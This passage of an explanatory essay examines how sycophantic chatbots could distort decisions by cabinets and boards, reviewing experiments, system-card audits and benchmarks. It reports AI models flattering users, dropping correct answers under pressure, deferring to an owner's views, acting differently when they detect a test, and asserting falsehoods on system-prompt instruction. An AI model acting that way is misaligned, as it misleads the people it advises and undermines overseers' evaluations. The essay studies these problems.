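If the ministers had found nine different facts, the cabinet would have been right to be 97% sure. If they had all found the same two facts and each had also found one that the others hadn't, the cabinet would have five facts and should be 88% sure. These figures also assume that the chatbot did not choose facts to please the ministers. If it did so whenever it could, like the factual sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model, the three facts would justify being only about 69% sure.

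The ministers could avoid the error by listing their facts instead of reporting how sure they are. The illustration shows how large the error could be, but not how often real groups make it.

A leader could also bring the group a case that a chatbot helped to write. This might improve the discussion, since de Jong and colleagues point out that groups easily dismiss badly expressed ideas regardless of their merit. But good writing can hide a lack of thought. A finance director who could once tell from a muddled memo that a plan was half-formed might now have to check every figure to find out.

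A leader who tells colleagues that the AI agrees could add to the pressure on them. De Jong and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people conformed to a smaller majority when it included an AI. A chief executive with one ally and a chatbot might therefore be harder to oppose than one with only the ally.

Finally, the group might share one assistant with access to its documents. If those documents are based on the assumption that sanctions work, the assistant's answers may be too, and every member will see answers with the same flaw. But members who know they share a source are less likely to count its evidence more than once, and any of them can ask it to argue the opposite case in front of the others. A shared assistant also can't agree with everyone when members disagree. It might favour the leader, the majority or whoever wrote last, and each would affect the group very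 differently.

### Whether AI can bring out missing information

AI could help a group by getting its members to share what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five people recruited online. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 (good points minus bad ones) on the full set of facts, and its nearest rival scored 2. But the researchers divided the facts among the members so that the rival looked best to each of them, with a score of 3 against only 1 or 2 for the best city.

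GPT-4o facilitated 70 of the groups. It had no information about the cities, but it posted a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts, on average, than groups with no help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. But 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human facilitators did not significantly improve decisions either.

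Missing information was only part of the problem, because in 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator, a simple count of the facts members mentioned would have put the best city first. The groups' choices depended more on what members said about the rival city, which everyone had reason to favour at the start, than on what they said about the best city.

Agreeable chatbots could put a cabinet in a similar position. If each minister has received mostly facts that favour sanctions, they will all arrive at the meeting supporting sanctions, and hearing the remaining facts may not change their minds. However, the participants in this experiment were strangers with no leader and no stake in the choice of city.

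### What happened when AI supported a dissenter

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, randomly divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. Each group held two 20-minute discussions by text chat, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one.

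Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In one version of the AI discussion, GPT-4o questioned the majority's view in the chat after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this. Lee and colleagues expected it to make juniors feel safer, because nobody else could tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI.

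The table shows the juniors' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, and how much they typed in the group chat.

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI objected | AI objected and relayed private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

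The private channel backfired, as juniors who had it felt less safe and more marginalised than they did without AI. They seemed to type more, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Interviews suggest this was because some seniors disregarded the AI. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior lost little when seniors ignored an objection that the AI had come up with, but saw their own argument fail when seniors ignored one the junior had sent through it. Sending an argument through the AI hid the junior's identity but also made the argument easier to dismiss.

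The version of the AI that only raised its own objections made juniors more satisfied, though they felt no safer. It is less clear whether it improved decisions. Across the study, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior said the AI's objections "made me see the seniors' point of view again". An AI like this could therefore make dissenters more comfortable with losing an argument without making leaders reconsider. Neither task had a correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the seniors should have given way.

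Seniors also complained that the AI changed its position as the group's opinion changed, a predictable weakness in a system designed to question whatever the majority thinks. A finance director who has argued for 40 million dollars all year is harder to dismiss than a program that would have argued for 60 million if everyone else had wanted 40. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring groups to respond to the AI's objections before they vote, which would at least make the objections harder to ignore.

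Only about 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, so the averages are imprecise. Participants averaged 27 years old and played assigned roles. A real subordinate has more to lose by speaking openly and might value the disguise more. Lee and colleagues accept that a private channel could still be useful in organisations that severely punish dissent.

### When the group adopts the model's preference

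AI could also lead a group towards a view that none of its members held at first. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between competing business strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, and using technology to replace workers or to assist them. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually favoured the same strategies regardless of the company's situation, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change this.

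The researchers call such advice "trendslop" because it follows management fashion. They think models learn from their training text to associate some ideas, such as assisting workers, with progress and others with being outdated. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also share a preference for AI, repeatedly ranking it first when users asked for recommendations in several fields. A board that asks a chatbot where to invest might therefore get a recommendation for AI whether or not it suits the company.

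Unlike sycophancy, a fixed preference of this kind does not depend on what the user thinks. It would bring the views of directors who disagreed closer together. That would count as convergence in an experiment like Conlon and Schwardmann's, even if the advice was wrong for the company.

A model's sycophancy can also conflict with its fixed preferences. The chatbot in Maier and colleagues' experiment was much more generous to charity when it made the decision itself than when it advised people. Leaders may be more likely to hear the model's preference if they ask an open question, and agreement if they state an opinion first.

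Either tendency could make a group look more united than its evidence justifies. Suppose five directors separately ask the same model whether to automate a warehouse, and it advises all of them to use technology to assist the workers instead. They arrive at the meeting in agreement and take this as a sign that they are right, although all five opinions came from the same model. Comparing themselves with competitors may not reveal the problem, because those directors may have asked the same model too. The trendslop simulations included no directors, however, so they show what models recommend but not whether boards follow the advice.

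None of these studies followed a real leadership group over time. Most of the experiments brought people together for a single session, while ministers may work together for years. Ministers know whose judgment to trust, and they get separate information from their departments. They could learn from experience that an assistant's advice is poor. But they also learn which opinions annoy the president, and those who keep objecting may lose their jobs.

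A useful study of a cabinet would record each minister's view privately before and after they consulted an AI, and again after the cabinet met. Without those records, researchers who saw the ministers agree with their president could not tell whether a chatbot had persuaded them, the president had silenced them, or they had agreed from the start.

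## Who decides how agreeable a leader's AI is

Several people and institutions influence how readily a president's chatbot agrees. The developer trains it, and the developer's owner can influence that training. The government that deploys it can write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The president decides what to tell it and whether to let it remember earlier chats. Some developers report that their newer models are less sycophantic, but a model that is frank with most users can still become agreeable with a particular one.

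### Sycophancy in the current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 simulated investigations. In each, one AI put the model in a scenario, often by playing its user, and another scored the transcript on several dozen traits. One was sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Anthropic found the model less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. It also says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't show how often Claude will flatter a chief executive.

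Anthropic's definition of sycophancy does not clearly cover selecting arguments to suit the user, which is probably the kind of sycophancy leaders encounter most. The closest measure in the audit is "important omissions", or failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. The model was broadly similar to other recent Claude models on this measure. The audit also has limited coverage of very long conversations, so it provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a president who returns to the same question for months.

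A franker AI can also be more discouraging. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on discouraging replies and warmth. If users dislike this tone, Anthropic may find it hard to keep reducing sycophancy.

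A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In November, Anthropic replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed. If it was franker when it suspected a test, the audit would understate how sycophantic it is with real users.

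OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think ChatGPT's sycophancy is as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

*Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) reports that Google said Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon in late November, but none for the more recent Gemini 4 Neon.

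Outside tests are less encouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists results from April 2026 on a benchmark in which users press a model to change its position. The sycophancy rate was 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 34% for the much older GPT-4o. With 100 cases per model, chance would rarely produce a 19-point gap, so newer models are not always less sycophantic. All of these models are now several releases old.

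*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a more recent test by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results for individual models, so a minister cannot use it to choose between them.

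Repeated pressure from a user can also make a model more agreeable. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports a study from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but could end up repeating it after several rounds of pressure. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

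It is unclear whether sycophancy is declining. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, while Anthropic reports improvement.

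These findings can all be true, because Anthropic compared only its own models, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured only the first reply to an unfamiliar problem. A company could make its chatbot less gushing without stopping it from giving in under pressure.

### What memory adds

Most tests start with an empty conversation, but a chief executive who uses the same assistant every day has built up a history with it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, asked for advice on personal conflicts, and measured how often the replies avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong.

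The largest increases came from memory profiles, which are short summaries of what a model has learned about a user. Agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with replies given without any history. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either, so memory does not always make a model more sycophantic.

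Artificial conversations that did not come from the participants also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long conversation may therefore make some models more agreeable even if it contains no personal information about the user.

Jain and colleagues also found that a model's political explanations came to reflect the user's views only when the model could infer those views. Participants said that GPT-4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the cases where participants said a model had understood them, its explanations moved closer to their views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

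A president's views are much easier to infer than a student's, because thousands of the president's speeches and articles about them may be in a model's training data. A model that can identify the user may not need any stored history to tailor its answer. Jain and colleagues did not test public figures, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

How a product stores memories also affects how agreeable its AI is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used memory systems with models that simply received the earlier chats. Across three memory systems and five models, using memory systems made sycophancy worse. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. As simple remedies, the paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the history.

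The first remedy suggests one way the problem could arise. Suppose a president says that sanctions are working, and the chatbot replies that imports have recovered. If the system stores only the president's side, the next conversation will begin with the president's opinion but not the evidence against it. If it stores both sides, the chatbot can at least remind the president that they have discussed this before.

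Even a one-paragraph profile raised agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. But an assistant that remembers the terms of a treaty or a company's debts gives more useful advice, and a leader who turned off memory would have to explain them again each time. A better compromise would be to keep facts about the problem and delete the leader's opinions about it, though the two are often hard to separate.

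### Whether rank makes a chatbot more deferential

Leaders may also mention their position or expertise to an AI. Illingworth ran a small version of the UNESCO test, presenting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with three false claims about climate change in 27 conversations and pressing them with plain disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and made-up evidence. One model gave way. The paper's title identifies it as ChatGPT, which stopped correcting the user after being told that the user was a scientist. Twenty-seven conversations are too few to show how often this happens.

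A chatbot should take a virologist's objection to its statement about a virus more seriously than a random user's. But a chief executive's job title is weak evidence about next year's sales, and a president's is no evidence about whether imports have recovered. A model that has learned to defer to expertise might not distinguish it from rank.

Anthropic's audit also measured whether the model treated unverifiable claims of authority or permission as verified. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Claude Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5. This shows that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming more sceptical of people who claim authority. It does not show that Claude agrees more with a president's opinions, because the measure concerns requests that the model would otherwise refuse. None of these tests compared the model's answers to the same question from a head of government and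 from a junior official, though this would be easy to do.

### When the leader owns the model

Elon Musk is the best-known example of a leader who also controls a chatbot. His company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He suggested that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

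xAI gave a similar explanation on X a few days later. When users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the system prompt to correct this.

In November 2025, users posted replies in which Grok praised Musk extravagantly, for example by rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to produce absurd answers. This explanation seems incomplete, because some of the posted questions were plain comparisons. But we cannot tell from the replies alone whether the praise came from Grok's training, its system prompt or material it had found on X.

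If xAI's explanation of the July episode is right, Grok consulted the views of its owner, Musk, without needing an order to do so. This differed from ordinary sycophancy because Grok deferred to Musk rather than to the person asking. A president who consulted it might have heard Musk's view presented as a machine's, which could have made that president's opinion more or less extreme. If Musk had asked, Grok might have found his posts and agreed with them, in which case its agreement would have given him no new information.

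xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), updated about a month after the July episode, names malicious use and loss of control as the two main categories of risk that the company considers. A model that favours its owner's opinions does not fit easily into either, since the owner is in control and may intend no harm.

Few leaders own an AI company, but many run organisations that can write their own system prompts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. The employee who writes the prompt for a chief executive's AI assistant works for the chief executive, and so has an obvious reason to make the assistant more agreeable if the chief executive complains that it is argumentative. A board that wanted the assistant to give frank advice could make someone outside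 the chief executive's control responsible for the prompt.

### What a leader can do alone

The simplest countermeasure is to ask the AI for criticism. This probably reduces agreement but does not necessarily improve the advice. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on TruthfulQA Adversarial n=50* lists a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave sycophantic responses to 23 of 50 questions. With fixed guardrails against sycophancy, it gave two. But a model could also get this result by rejecting everything the user said, true or false.

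Suppose 70% of a chief executive's plans are sound. An ordinary chatbot approves 90% of the sound plans and 60% of the bad ones. When the chief executive asks it to be critical, it approves half as many of each, or 45% of the sound plans and 30% of the bad ones. Another chatbot is better at recognising bad plans, and approves 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the bad ones.

| Chatbot | Chance that an approved plan is sound | Chance that a rejected plan is bad |
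|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 63% |
| Told to be critical | 78% | 35% |
| Better at recognising bad plans | 88% | 75% |

The critical chatbot approves fewer plans than the ordinary one, but its approval is no more informative, and its objections are much less informative. The chief executive already knew that 30% of the plans were bad, so an objection that raises the chance that a plan is bad to 35% adds little. A chief executive who noticed this would start to ignore the objections, including the correct ones.

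Tests of countermeasures should therefore measure accuracy separately from agreement. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used separate scales for sycophancy and truthfulness to score 8,830 responses from three generations of Gemini under three guardrail conditions. Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to measure what people learned, and found that random examples helped more than contradiction did. A leader may therefore gain more by hiding an opinion than by asking for objections to it.

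There is some evidence that models agree more often when users state their position in the first message than when they raise it after the model has answered (Fanous and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues). A president who wants to discuss a personal view of sanctions would therefore do better to ask for an assessment first and give the opinion afterwards. This will not always be enough, because models in the UNESCO test often abandoned correct answers when users objected. The president should keep the first answer and distrust any later change that comes without a new fact.

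Presenting a plan as someone else's may also help. Jain and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. The leader could write "a minister proposes sanctions" instead of "I propose sanctions". But if the leader writes "my rival proposes sanctions", the chatbot may criticize the plan because the wording suggests that the leader wants criticism. The neutral version is more useful because it reveals less about which answer the leader wants.

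A leader can also describe a dispute twice, once from each side, and see whether the chatbot supports whoever is asking. Mikah Sargent of TWiT.tv tried this on ChatGPT with a made-up argument. He turned off saved memories and custom instructions, and started a new temporary chat for each test. Without those precautions, the second conversation might have drawn on the first. If the verdict changes with the narrator, the chatbot's support is worth little on that question. If the verdict stays the same, it could still be wrong, so the method can expose sycophancy but cannot confirm that an answer is right.

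Except for the number puzzle, the evidence for these methods covers only the models' replies. None of the tests shows that leaders who used the methods made better decisions. On factual questions, a model that agrees less with false beliefs is more accurate almost by definition. For a question such as whether to enter a new market, the benefit is plausible but unproven. The leader also has to want an independent answer enough to write the question carefully, which a leader looking for support is unlikely to do.

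### Whether users want more flattery

Developers might make their chatbots more agreeable if users reward them for it. Participants preferred validation in studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, which compared support with opposition. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study slightly preferred less flattery, but that study compared two degrees of support, so the results do not conflict.

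The form of the flattery probably matters too. In *Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user of Google's developer forum complained that the model's constant praise had made them much less willing to use it. This is one person's experience, and it concerns open praise, which is easy to notice. Approval presented as calm, apparently balanced analysis is less likely to annoy people. Jain and colleagues also cite a study in which agreeable behaviour increased trust when the model was less friendly, which may be because a cool tone makes agreement seem more sincere.

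If so, the market could push developers to remove compliments, because users complain about them, but give less reason to remove a more persuasive kind of sycophancy, a slanted choice of arguments that users take for objectivity. Benchmark scores could then improve while leaders continued to receive one-sided advice.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" across 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality would solve that problem, but it would also let the leaders who most dislike criticism choose the least critical adviser, even if users on average prefer moderate agreement.

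Little is known about how agreeable powerful people want their AI advisers to be. None of these studies compared leaders with other users or offered leaders a choice between a franker and a more agreeable adviser. A chief executive who will lose money on a bad acquisition has a strong reason to want the truth, but one who has already announced the acquisition may mainly want arguments to give the board. The same person could also want frank advice in private and a supportive answer to show colleagues.

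Asking leaders which kind of assistant they prefer would not settle the question, since few would admit to wanting flattery. A better study would give executives two assistants for several months, one more agreeable than the other, and record which one they used before making a decision and which they used when they had to defend one they had already made.
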